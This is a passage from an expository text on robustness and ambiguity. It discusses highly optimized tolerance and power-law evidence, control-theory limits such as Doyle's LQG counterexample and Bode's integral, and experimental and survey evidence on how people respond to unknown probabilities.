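| What the designer minimises | Protection | Expected loss if the probabilities are right | Expected loss if they are swapped | Largest possible loss |
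|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 7.5 and 2.5 | 0.160 | 0.373 | 0.40 |
| Average squared loss | 6.75 and 3.25 | 0.164 | 0.292 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case average loss | 5 and 5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

The risk-averse designer raises her expected loss by less than 3 percent but cuts more than a fifth from the loss she would suffer if the probabilities were swapped. Evenly spread protection can therefore reflect either aversion to risk or distrust of the model, as an investor's caution can.

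### Do real losses follow the predicted pattern?

Highly optimized tolerance also predicts the exponent α. In Doyle and Carlson's model, the best design gives α = 1/d, where d is the dimension of the thing that the barriers divide. A forest has two dimensions, so α is 1/2 for forest fires. A document that an author cuts into a chain of linked web pages has one, so α is 1 for web files. Doyle and Carlson compared these predictions with 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land and 130,000 file transfers at Boston University, and found close agreement. In a rival theory, self-organized criticality, systems drift to a critical density without any design. Its standard forest fire model gives an exponent of about 0.15, which is much too low to match the fire data.

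Newman and colleagues, however, derived an exponent of 1 + 1/d from the forest model, or 3/2 in two dimensions. They pointed out that this was far from both the 1/2 measured for real fires and the value of about 1 that Carlson and Doyle had found in their simulations.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, by Manning, Carlson and Doyle, traces the disagreement to the density of barriers. When barriers are dense, patch size changes almost smoothly from place to place, and the exponent is 1 + 1/d. When barriers are sparse, neighbouring patches can differ greatly in size, and the exponent is 1/d. A single one-dimensional model gives an exponent of 2 for small events and 1 for large ones. The paper reports that 1/d agrees well with data on wildfires, web files and power outages. This explanation settles the mathematical dispute but makes the theory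 harder to refute, because in two dimensions it can now fit an exponent of either 1/2 or 3/2.

The measured exponents are also uncertain. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) fits only the upper tail of each data set and obtains about 1.2 for wildfires, 1.5 for web transfers and 1.3 for blackouts. The first two are well above 1/d. Its tests rule out a power law for the web transfers and show that the wildfires fit one only with a cut-off at large sizes. The blackouts are consistent with a power law, but the estimate is based on only 59 events, and a log-normal distribution fits them about as well. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) lists estimates for blackouts from 0.35 to 1.30, depending on the fit, a range that includes the theory's values for both one and two dimensions.

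For wildfires, *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports power-law exponents from 0.3 to 0.8 across data sets and finds that a log-normal distribution describes Canadian fires better. In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005) fitted several fire catalogues with an exponent of 1/2 by adding cut-offs at both ends. The upper cut-off matters when planning for extreme fires. In *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions*, Moore and Altmann (2026) find that a power law fits most Australian bushfires but overestimates the chance of the very largest.

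The evidence that losses are mostly small, with a few huge ones, is stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent. Moritz and colleagues counted about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California, and the largest 15 accounted for half of the burned area.

Even a perfect match would not prove that anyone had optimised the system. *Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) obtains an exponent near 1/2 without assuming any design, from fires that spread and die out at nearly equal rates. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces the pattern in blackouts to the sizes of cities, because the number of customers who lose power depends mostly on the largest city in the disconnected area. Doyle and Carlson say that nobody had deliberately optimised the forests or websites in their data as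 a whole.

Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of these systems. The claim about fragility does not depend on it, and researchers can test that claim more directly by changing the disturbances and measuring the damage.

### Moving the lightning

Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, optimised the planting of a simulated forest of 128 by 128 cells for lightning centred on one corner, then moved the centre to random places without replanting. A forest designed by a single planner did much worse after the move. The move did far less harm when between 16 and 1,024 owners each managed a square plot for their own benefit.

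A single planner puts nearly all the firebreaks near the dangerous corner. Separate owners also build firebreaks far from it, to keep out fires from badly protected neighbours. With 16 owners, the firebreaks are already spread almost evenly over the forest, and their total area grows as the number of owners rises to 1,024. The worst-case designer also spreads protection more evenly and adds more of it, but the owners do so without doubting the lightning model.

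With fewer than 256 owners, the forest's performance under the original lightning pattern stays fairly close to the single planner's in most settings. But large fires become more common as ownership becomes more divided, so dividing ownership makes the forest less vulnerable to a change in the lightning pattern partly by allowing more large fires under the original one.

Evidence from biology is less direct. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) randomly varied the parameters of three published models of how cells control their division and measured how strongly the results depended on each reaction. In a model of the checkpoint that responds to DNA damage, 13 of 40 reactions accounted for 95 percent of the sensitivity. The same share came from 29 of 44 reactions in a model of the checkpoint before a cell copies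 its DNA, and from 57 of 74 in a model of the whole cycle.

Nayak and colleagues conclude that cell division is robust yet fragile, and note that many of the sensitive reactions are targets of cancer drugs. But sensitivity is strongly concentrated only in the first model, and uneven sensitivity does not show that evolution made cells fragile in some places by making them robust in others.

### Doyle's counterexample

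Doyle found a more severe fragility in control theory two decades before his work on forests. Engineers in the 1970s often designed controllers by assuming linear equations, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, much as economists do in the planning problems described earlier. If such a controller can observe the whole system directly, the best design has a large safety margin. The system stays stable even if the controller's instrument is only a little over half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger.

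Most controllers have to estimate the state of the system from noisy measurements, and engineers hoped for a similar guarantee for these controllers. Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* showed that there is no such guarantee.

His counterexample is a system with two variables that drifts away if left alone, one instrument and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on errors relative to the cost of using the instrument, and let w be the size of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. Define

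f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + w)

The best controller for this model makes the system unstable if the instrument is stronger than the model assumes by a factor of more than 1 + 1/(fd). With q = w = 60, both f and d equal 10, so the system becomes unstable if the instrument is more than 1 percent too strong. It also becomes unstable if the instrument is more than 8 percent too weak. As q and w grow, both margins shrink toward zero.

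So a controller can be optimal for its baseline model and still fail because of an error too small to notice in advance. This gave engineers a strong reason to develop robust control.

### Bode's integral

No controller can suppress every disturbance, however good the design. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the reason in 1945. At each frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. When S is below one, feedback suppresses the disturbance, and when S is above one, feedback amplifies it. For a linear system that is stable without feedback, and whose response fades fast enough at high frequencies,

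∫ log S(ω) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upward. Any suppression at some frequencies therefore requires amplification at others. Engineers compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone presses it down in another. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive, so there is more amplification than suppression.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The natural logarithm of one tenth is about −2.3, so the other frequencies must contribute +2.3. If the amplification is spread evenly over a band ten units wide, disturbances there grow by 26 percent. Over two units they grow to 3.2 times their size, and over one unit to ten times. In theory, a wide enough band would make the amplification negligible, but the width is limited in practice because instruments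 respond only up to a certain speed and models become unreliable at high frequencies.

The reservoir manager faces this limit when she uses the gates to steady the water level. If she strongly suppresses slow changes in the level, her corrections make some faster changes worse. With the gates left alone, a reservoir with twice the surface area rises half as much for the same extra inflow, however quickly the inflow changes. If she does not know how quickly inflows will vary, she therefore has a reason to add storage capacity rather than adjust the gates more aggressively.

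Bode's result implies that a worst-case controller may do nothing. Suppose the manager fears disturbances at every frequency equally and wants to minimize the largest value of S. If the system is stable without her, she cannot get that value below one, because the logarithm of S averages zero, and she can achieve one by leaving the gates alone. Engineers avoid this outcome by specifying which frequencies matter most, which makes the controller less effective at the rest. If the system is unstable without her, doing nothing is unsafe and she has to accept some amplification.

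Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, prove a related limit for networks whose parts influence one another linearly. They measure responsiveness by how strongly the network reacts to outside signals, and robustness by r, the smallest change in its links that could make it unstable. If the links work equally in both directions,

responsiveness ≤ (share of nodes under direct control)/(2r)

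If a network becomes twice as responsive while the share of its nodes under control stays the same, the formula's upper limit on the error it can tolerate therefore halves. Controlling more nodes raises this limit, so a designer who wants both responsiveness and robustness has a reason to accumulate control.

Simulated networks, including some with an optimal controller, showed the same trade-off. When Pasqualetti and colleagues applied an algorithm that rearranges ecological networks to increase the abundance of species, the networks became both more responsive and more fragile. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so a badly designed network can be both sluggish and fragile.

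### Outside the set of models

A worst-case agent is safe from the errors it has allowed for, but its precautions can make it more vulnerable to others. In an earlier example, a central bank moved its interest rate by 0.54 points for each point by which inflation missed its target when it trusted its model. It moved the rate by 0.90 points when it feared that up to 1.1 times each miss might carry over to the next period and that the rate's effect could be from 0.5 to 1.5.

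Suppose the carry-over is 0.9 as expected, but the effect of the interest rate is really 2.5, which is outside the bank's range. After a miss of 1, the trusting bank's next miss is

0.9 − 2.5 × 0.54 = −0.45

and later misses shrink further. The robust bank's next miss is

0.9 − 2.5 × 0.90 = −1.35

so each miss is larger than the last and inflation swings out of control. The robust bank had prepared for a persistent economy and a weak instrument, and its forceful response is dangerous when the instrument is much stronger than it thought possible. A wider range would have protected it, but would also have made its policy less effective in the cases it originally feared.

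The designer who faces two hazards has a similar problem if there is a third she never considered. Whether she bought 10 units of protection or 11.2, none of it is aimed at the third hazard.

General-purpose protection can help, even if she chooses it for other reasons. Suppose she can hold some units in a reserve that works against any hazard, but each is only 60 percent as effective as a unit aimed at the hazard that strikes. With 10 units in total, the trusting designer keeps about 5.3 in the reserve and aims the rest at the likely hazard. The worst-case designer keeps all 10 in the reserve, because they are then worth 6 aimed units against each known hazard, while splitting them evenly between the two would give her only 5. If the third hazard strikes, she loses 0.17 and the trusting designer loses 0.31.

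If they can choose how much to buy at the earlier price of 0.016, the trusting designer buys about 9.5 units and the worst-case designer about 10.2. Distrust therefore makes the worst-case designer hold far more of her protection in general-purpose form but hardly increases the total. But she gains some safety from the unknown hazard only by accident. If reserve units were less than half as effective as aimed ones, she would divide all her protection between the two hazards she knows about and have none against the unknown one.

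## Laboratory experiments on people facing unknown probabilities

Laboratory experiments can test whether people follow the decision rules that theories assume, because experimenters control how much subjects know about the odds. Most of these experiments study betting, fewer study investing, and very few study saving.

### The ambiguity premium

The ambiguity premium is what a person gives up to bet on known odds instead of unknown ones. Colin Camerer and Martin Weber surveyed the early experiments in 1992 and put the premium at around 10 to 20 percent of a bet's expected value. A maxmin agent betting on one of two colours in an urn of 100 balls has a premium of 10 percent if she thinks 45 to 55 of the balls could be her colour, and 20 percent if she thinks 40 to 60 could be.

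In *The Strength of Sensitivity to Ambiguity*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) estimated each subject's beliefs about the odds and then calculated that subject's ambiguity premium. Both beliefs and premiums varied widely between subjects. On average, subjects were about as sensitive to ambiguity as to ordinary risk.

Estimates of how common ambiguity aversion is depend on how researchers count it. In 2007 Yoram Halevy asked 142 people to price bets on four urns: one with known odds, one with unknown odds and two whose contents were decided by lottery. Only 28 of them, about 20 percent, behaved as if neutral to ambiguity, and these were mostly the people who priced the bets on the lottery-filled urns consistently. Some apparent ambiguity aversion may therefore be difficulty in combining probabilities. Halevy also made no allowance for careless answers, so a small pricing error could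 make a neutral person look averse.

### Long shots and losses

In a 2015 review of the experiments, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen described a fourfold pattern in how people respond to ambiguity, or unknown odds. People tend to avoid ambiguity about fairly likely gains and unlikely losses, but often seek it for unlikely gains and fairly likely losses. The evidence is more mixed for losses than for gains.

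A maxmin agent never seeks ambiguity, so the rule cannot explain this pattern. A generalisation called α-maxmin comes closer. It gives weight α to the worst model and 1 − α to the best one, so α = 1 is the maxmin rule. Suppose α is 0.6 and a bet pays $100. If the chance of winning is between 40 and 60 percent, the bet is worth

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48

which is less than the $50 that a known even chance is worth. If the chance is between 0 and 30 percent, the bet is worth 0.4 × 30 = $12, which is more than a known chance of 10 percent. A small probability has more room to be higher than expected than to be lower, so even a mildly pessimistic person can like the unknown version.

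The same α makes her avoid ambiguity about both unlikely and fairly likely losses. People tend to avoid it only when losses are unlikely, so fitting the whole pattern requires a different α for losses. Someone who follows this pattern may hedge less when she doesn't know the odds. She may keep a speculative long shot because its odds are unclear, or decline to pay for better information about a loss she already expects.

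### Dividing a budget among three states

Subjects in Ellsberg's experiment must choose one urn or the other. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) let people choose how much ambiguity to bear. Their 154 subjects were students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. Each of three possible states had a security that paid one token if that state occurred and nothing otherwise. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the first and third.

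In each of 50 rounds, a computer set new prices at random and the subject divided a budget among the three securities. Each token was worth 50 cents, and the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen round.

A subject could remove all ambiguity by holding equal amounts in the first and third states. Compare two portfolios of 60 tokens:

| | First state (unknown) | Second state (one third) | Third state (unknown) | Average payoff across models |
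|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in the unknown states | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Unequal in the unknown states | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 to 25 |

These two portfolios would be the same gamble if all three states were equally likely. But the first gives 30 tokens with probability one third and 15 otherwise under every model, while the second gives 30 tokens with a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds, depending on the model. Equalising the holdings is therefore hedging in the exact sense, because it closes the gap between the best and worst models. The risk remains, since the payoff can still be 15 or 30.

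People also equalise holdings because they dislike risk, so Ahn and colleagues used the other pairs of states as a comparison. They excluded portfolios with equal holdings in all three states or only one security. In 32 percent of the rest, holdings were nearly equal in the two states with unknown probabilities, compared with 26 and 28 percent for the two pairs that included the state with a known probability. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain only about 4 to 6 of the 32 percentage points.

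### How averse the subjects were

Ahn and colleagues estimated α for each subject, taking the set of models to be every way of dividing the two-thirds probability between the two unknown states. A subject with α above one half holds equal amounts in those two states as long as the ratio of the higher price to the lower is at most α/(1 − α). This range of price ratios is the portfolio version of the no-trade interval. The table gives the maximum ratio for several points in their distribution of estimates.

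| Percentile of subjects | α | Largest price ratio at which she equalises | Range for each unknown state in an equivalent maxmin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.506 | 1.02 | 33 to 34% |
| 75th | 0.562 | 1.28 | 29 to 37% |
| 90th | 0.632 | 1.72 | 25 to 42% |
| 95th | 0.706 | 2.40 | 20 to 47% |

The median subject is almost indistinguishable from someone who treats the three states as equally likely. A statistical test could not reject expected utility for 66 percent of subjects. Another 25 percent were significantly averse to ambiguity, and 10 percent were significantly attracted to it. The 10 percent figure is the least certain because, unless researchers assume a particular formula for utility, the choices of someone who seeks ambiguity can look like those of someone who ignores it.

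No subject had an α of 1, which Ahn and colleagues describe as the behaviour consistent with maxmin. But this rules out only maxmin subjects who take seriously the possibility that one of the unknown states has zero probability. An α between one half and 1 produces the same choices as the maxmin rule with a narrower set of models, as the last column shows. The experiment cannot separate how much doubt subjects have from how much they dislike it, so up to a quarter of them could be maxmin agents with moderate doubts.

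Some of these subjects may only have been pessimistic, giving extra weight to bad payoffs even when they knew the odds. When Ahn and colleagues allowed for this, the share who were significantly averse to ambiguity fell from 25 to 10 percent. *Ignorance, Uncertainty, and Strategic Consumption-Portfolio Decisions* (Luo, Nie and Wang, 2017) cites this experiment to support its robust model of saving and investing. It reports that about 40 percent of subjects showed significant pessimism or ambiguity aversion, but the published classification of subjects implies about 18 percent.

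### The same choices without a formula

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, reanalysed the same 154 subjects without assuming a particular utility function. They looked for choices that contradict each other. Suppose a subject buys more of the security for the second state than of the one for the first, even though the first is cheaper, and also buys more of the second than of the third when the third is cheaper. As with Ellsberg's urns, no single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first and third states, whose probabilities are unknown, would each need a probability below one third, but together they add up to two thirds.

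Real choices contain mistakes, so Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each subject's choices fit each theory. A score of 0.9 means that the choices fit the theory if we assume the subject wasted up to 10 percent of her budget. The table shows how many subjects passed each of two thresholds.

| Theory | Score above 0.85 | Score above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensible rule that allows several models | 83% | 68% |
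| α-maxmin | 71% | 40% |
| Any sensible rule that treats the states as equally likely | 66% | 45% |
| Expected utility with equally likely states | 54% | 29% |

α-maxmin fitted 43 percent of subjects better than any rule based on equal probabilities, while the reverse was true for 45 percent. The remaining 12 percent fitted both equally well. One subject held nearly equal amounts in the two unknown states in almost every round. Her score was 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under α-maxmin.

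The 43 percent can include people who seek ambiguity as well as people averse to it, since α-maxmin covers both. A pessimist who treats the three states alike would be counted in the 45 percent, along with expected-utility maximisers. α-maxmin includes expected utility as a special case, so it can never fit worse, which helps to explain why expected utility was the best fit for so few subjects here when Ahn and colleagues could not reject it for most of them. The best-fitting α was again just above one half for the typical subject, and below 0.65 for nearly all.

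There is still good evidence that some of the hedging is deliberate. Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who treated the states as equally likely but made random errors. Allowing several models improved the fit more for real subjects than for the simulated ones. Unknown odds also did not make people more erratic. In a separate experiment, 168 subjects who did the same task knowing that each state had a probability of one third were no more consistent.

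### Kinked or smooth?

Whether people have a real no-trade interval depends on whether their preferences have a kink where the ambiguity disappears. Prices in the portfolio experiment vary almost continuously, so a person with smooth ambiguity preferences should hardly ever choose exactly equal amounts. People chose equal amounts more often for the two states whose probabilities were unknown, which favours a kink. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model because it has too many unobserved parts for their method.

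Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2014) asked whether people want to hedge between two separate ambiguities. For example, suppose two urns are filled independently, each with 40 to 60 black balls out of 100. A bet on black from either urn pays $100, and a third bet uses a coin flip to choose the urn. Under the maxmin rule, all three bets are worth $40, because both urns could hold only 40 black balls. Under the smooth model, the coin-flip bet is worth more, because the two urns are unlikely both to have few black balls. With equal weights on 40 and 60 and φ(x) = −exp(−x/10), a bet on either urn alone is worth $45.66 and the coin-flip bet is worth $47.60.

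Among subjects who were sensitive to ambiguity, Cubitt and colleagues found more support for the smooth model than for α-maxmin. The two experiments test different predictions, and the same person could violate both models or appear to fit a different one in each experiment. None of the experiments described here reliably estimates the share of people who fit the smooth model.

### When subjects trade with one another

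Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, had subjects trade securities with one another in laboratory markets without knowing some of the probabilities. In their theory, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse trader refuses to hold an ambiguous portfolio over a range of prices. The holdings and prices in the experiment fitted this prediction.

Other traders have to hold the ambiguity that these traders refuse. Suppose ten traders share 100 securities that pay in one ambiguous state and 60 that pay in the other. If they split the imbalance equally, each holds 4 more of the first security than of the second. If five traders insist on equal amounts of both, the other five must each hold 8 more of the first, and they will do so only if it is cheaper. Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that ambiguity-averse traders can affect prices this way even when they avoid the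 ambiguous position themselves.

When one trader hedges, another becomes more exposed. The market still has the same number of securities, so the traders as a group have neither hedged nor accumulated.

### Prudence without a savings account

The evidence on storing is much thinner. The closest experiments test ambiguity prudence, which theorists connect with precautionary saving. *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity* (Baillon 2017) defines ambiguity prudence through choices that an experimenter can observe, adapting an existing test for prudence under risk. In that test, a person must accept an extra gamble that averages zero either when she is rich or when she is poor, and a prudent person takes it when she is rich. In the ambiguity version, roughly speaking, she must accept extra doubt about her chance of winning, and a prudent person prefers to have it where that chance is already good.

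In *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen had subjects make choices with unknown probabilities. Most decisions were consistent with both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity prudence.

This evidence supports one part of the theory of saving, but does not establish that people save more when they are unsure of the odds. Baillon shows that multiplier preferences, the penalised version of robust control, always imply prudence in his sense. But these preferences also have constant ambiguity aversion, which produces no extra saving in Osaki and Schlesinger's quadratic case. A person could therefore show prudence in the laboratory without saving more when she is unsure of the odds.

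A direct test would give subjects income now, make their later income ambiguous, and measure how much they save. Such experiments are rare. Most of the roughly twenty other works listed as citing Berger's paper on ambiguity prudence and saving are theoretical. A few concern experiments on attitudes to ambiguity, but judging by their titles, none is an experiment on saving. Saving experiments may exist outside that group.

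The portfolio results suggest that ambiguity aversion would increase saving only modestly. The earlier saver with logarithmic utility, whose income next year could be anything from 90 to 110, saved 5 under the maxmin rule, compared with 0.5 when she knew that 90 and 110 were equally likely. With an α of 0.6, which is higher than at least three quarters of the estimates by Ahn and colleagues, she would save about 1.5. This calculation assumes that people have the same attitude to ambiguity when saving as they do in a portfolio task, which nobody has established.

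### Doubting every model on the list

The experiments so far concern ambiguity. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tests whether people react differently when their list of models may be incomplete.

A subject who knows that an urn holds either 25 or 75 red balls, but not which, faces ambiguity. If the urn might also hold some other number, she faces misspecification as well. Aydogan and colleagues measured attitudes to risk, ambiguity and misspecification separately in three groups of subjects, and found that people treat them differently. A 2018 version of the paper placed misspecification between uncertainty about a listed set of models and Ellsberg's fully unknown urn.

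This is useful support for theories that penalise departures from a list of models instead of applying maxmin to the list alone.

Urn experiments can represent only a mild form of model uncertainty. However few possibilities the experimenter mentions, a subject knows that an urn of 100 balls holds between 0 and 100 red ones, so she can complete the list herself. A saver or a central bank cannot do this, because they may have overlooked an entire kind of event. Experiments with unlisted urns therefore provide little evidence of how strongly they would react to that possibility.

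### Payment, stakes and control

The way experimenters pay subjects can hide ambiguity aversion. Most ask several questions and pay for one chosen at random. A subject can then hedge by betting on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black in another, much as if she had split her stake between the colours. Each answer makes her look unconcerned about ambiguity.

*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) provided the first direct evidence on this problem. Paying subjects for one randomly selected choice roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of ambiguity-averse subjects combined their decisions in this way. Dembo and colleagues argue that this matters less for the portfolio experiment, where subjects made 50 different choices without knowing later prices. That seems right, but estimates of ambiguity aversion from simpler experiments that pay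 this way may be too low.

Small stakes are a more serious obstacle to applying the results elsewhere. A subject in the portfolio experiment could win at most $50 of the experimenters' money. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) derives a measure of ambiguity aversion from multiplier preferences. A value of θ estimated from a small bet may not apply to a large one, and a simple calculation shows why.

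Suppose a person counts utility in dollars, has a baseline probability of one half, and values an ambiguous $10 bet at $4.50. Under multiplier preferences, her θ is about 25. With that θ, she values a $100 bet at about $17, and she never values such a bet at more than $17.33, however large the prize. A maxmin agent who values the $10 bet at $4.50 values the $100 bet at $45. If people show a clear ambiguity premium on small bets but do not undervalue large ones as severely as a fixed θ implies, either their preferences are closer to maxmin or their θ rises with the stakes.

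The portfolio experiment also gave subjects a fresh budget each round, so their choices cannot show whether, at a middling price, they would sell an ambiguous asset they already owned, as a maxmin investor would, or keep it, as Bewley's investor would.

Most importantly for accumulation, subjects had to spend their whole budget every round and could not earn more tokens or buy spare capacity. The sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and subjects did not learn which state had occurred until the end, so they had no new information to respond to. The portfolio task therefore measures how people allocate a fixed budget, but it cannot measure how much they would store or how strongly they would intervene.

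Subjects also had no way to change the odds. An experimenter could offer to sell them that control. In an earlier example, a project paid 100 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and a maxmin agent would pay up to 30 to fix that probability at 0.5. An agent with an α of 0.6 values the project at 44 and would pay at most 6. Subjects who offered far more than their portfolio choices implied would be showing a taste for control that ambiguity aversion does not explain.

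## Surveys and market data: household portfolios and the rush to safe assets

Outside the laboratory, people use their own money and decide how much to save as well as which assets to hold, but researchers know much less about the odds these people have in mind. The best evidence on households comes from surveys that measure ambiguity aversion with a game like Ellsberg's and compare the answers with what the same people own.

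### What ambiguity-averse households own

In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) gave such a game to 3,258 members of an American internet panel in the spring of 2012. Each respondent chose between two boxes of 100 purple and orange balls and could win $15 by drawing a purple ball. One box held 50 purple balls, and the mix in the other was unknown. The survey then changed the number of purple balls in the known box until the respondent was roughly indifferent between the two. A respondent who reached that point at 40 purple balls had an ambiguity aversion of 10 points, the difference between 50 and 40.

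About 52 percent of respondents were averse to ambiguity, 38 percent sought it and 10 percent were neutral. The average score was only 1.8 points, but the standard deviation was 21. The table shows how holdings differ for someone whose score is one standard deviation higher, after controlling for wealth, income, education, financial literacy, trust, risk aversion and other factors.

| Outcome | Average | Difference for one standard deviation more aversion |
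|---|---|---|
| Owns equities | 23% | −2.0 points |
| Share of financial assets in equities, among owners | 51% | −4.0 points |
| Owns foreign equities | 13% | −2.6 points |
| Owns shares in her employer, among employees | 5% | +1.4 points |
| Sold equities in the 2008–09 crisis, among those who owned some | 7% | +4.5 points |

The results for the equity share and for employers' shares are the least certain, because they are significant only at the 10 percent level.

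All these differences are in how households divide their wealth among assets. Dimmock and colleagues compare people with similar wealth, so a household with a smaller share in equities holds more in bank accounts and bonds. This fits the theory of investing but doesn't show whether ambiguity-averse households save more.

Dimmock and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion reduces equity ownership as much as having $238,000 less wealth, an effect they call large. But one standard deviation is also a large difference in attitude, roughly that between someone who is neutral and someone who treats the unknown box as if it held 29 purple balls. If everyone became neutral, the average ambiguity-aversion score would fall by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and by the same estimate ownership would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. Ambiguity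 aversion therefore helps explain differences in equity ownership among Americans, but it doesn't explain why most of them own no equities.

The true effect may be larger, since some respondents answered carelessly. When Dimmock and colleagues kept only people with consistent answers and at least $500 in financial assets, the fall in ownership was 4.7 percentage points instead of 2.0.

They also used their estimates in a market model by Bossaerts and colleagues. Ambiguity attitudes raised the equity premium by 0.3 percentage points, or by 1.2 points when they used only the consistent respondents. The effect is much smaller than in the earlier example, where everyone shared the same strong doubts and the premium doubled. People who like ambiguity are willing to hold much of what ambiguity-averse people avoid.

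### Hedges that depend on familiarity

Among people who owned equities, each additional standard deviation of ambiguity aversion was associated with an 11.7 percentage point higher chance of owning their employer's shares, although this estimate rests on only 155 people. Employees may feel that they know the company, and so consider a narrower range of models for it than for the market as a whole. The choice is still surprising for cautious people, because if the company fails they lose their jobs and their savings together.

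The same thing happens with individual companies. Boyle and colleagues' theory predicts that an ambiguity-averse investor who understands a few companies, but not the market as a whole, will concentrate on those few. One standard deviation more ambiguity aversion raised the share of equities held in individual companies by 46 percentage points among equity owners who rated their knowledge of the stock market as very low, and lowered it by 13 points among other owners. The sample had only 319 owners, so the exact sizes are doubtful, but the opposite signs are what the theory predicts.

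These people are hedging against the models they distrust. They are safer only if familiarity with a company gives them real knowledge of its prospects. The median owner of individual stocks in this survey held shares in only two companies.

A 2018 survey in the Netherlands also supports the idea that perceived ambiguity matters, and not just dislike of it. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, reports that the survey asked some 300 investors and 230 non-investors about a familiar company's shares, a local stock index, a foreign stock index and Bitcoin. Investors who perceived less ambiguity about an asset were more likely to own it, and more ambiguity-averse investors were less likely to own Bitcoin.

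### Risk aversion, distrust and lack of money

A household might avoid stocks because it dislikes risk, distrusts other people or has little to invest. Dimmock and colleagues can distinguish ambiguity aversion from these explanations better than most researchers can.

Their game compares one gamble with another for the same prize, so risk aversion affects both sides equally. They also measured risk aversion directly, but in the full sample, people who appeared more risk averse were unexpectedly more likely to own equities. This result came from a small group who reported extreme risk seeking. Controlling for such a measure may not remove the effect of true risk aversion.

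The direction of the results is better evidence that the measure captures more than risk aversion. A risk-averse investor should want foreign equities, because they diversify her portfolio, and should avoid her employer's shares, because her wages already depend on the company. Ambiguity-averse respondents did the opposite in both cases.

Distrust is a harder alternative explanation to dismiss, because a suspicious respondent might think the unknown box was rigged. Choosing the winning colour would have protected respondents against rigging, but the survey did not let them. Dimmock and colleagues later let 250 people choose the colour and found no significant difference in their answers. The main results also held after controlling for whether respondents thought most people could be trusted.

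Poor households may own no equities because small fees and the trouble of opening an account outweigh any gain. But lack of money does not explain why ambiguity aversion had a larger effect among households with at least $500 in financial assets. In that group, a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion lowered ownership by 3.7 percentage points, from an average of 37 percent.

The crisis result could still reflect reverse causation. People reported their sales in May 2009 and played the game three years later, so those who sold in a panic might have become more ambiguity averse afterwards. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) makes this somewhat less likely. It measured the attitudes of 2,177 Dutch people up to six times between November 2018 and May 2021, a period that included the market crash of March 2020,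 and found that those attitudes were largely stable.

### Do averse households end up with more?

von Gaudecker and colleagues used real events instead of boxes. Respondents chose between a lottery with known odds and a €20 prize that depended, for example, on whether €1,000 invested in the Dutch stock index would be worth more than €1,100 after six months. On average, people treated that event as equivalent to a 36 percent chance. They gave the same 36 percent to the index investment falling below €950, but only 42 percent to a prize that paid in either case. Ordinary probabilities would have added up to 72 percent.

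This underreaction to differences in likelihood is distinct from ambiguity aversion, and it is consistent with the preference for ambiguous long shots in laboratory experiments. Von Gaudecker and colleagues used both traits, along with how erratically each person chose, to sort people into four groups of 20 to 30 percent each. One group was nearly neutral to ambiguity, one was averse to it, one was mildly attracted to it, and one chose so inconsistently that its choices revealed little about its attitudes.

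The nearly neutral group had the riskiest portfolios and the averse group had the safest, even after von Gaudecker and colleagues controlled for financial wealth and risk aversion. The averse group also had the lowest financial wealth of the four, which at first sight counts against the idea that distrust leads people to accumulate wealth.

But wealth is a poor guide to saving, because it also depends on returns. In the earlier example of Maenhout's rule, an investor who trusted her model kept 47 percent of her wealth in equities and one who doubted it kept 23 percent. Suppose the bond pays 2 percent a year, equities return 6 points more on average, and each investor saves $1,000 a year for 30 years. The trusting investor can expect to have about $64,000 and the doubting one about $51,000. The doubting investor would have to save 27 percent more to expect the same wealth. If she saved 20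 percent more, she would still look poorer in a survey.

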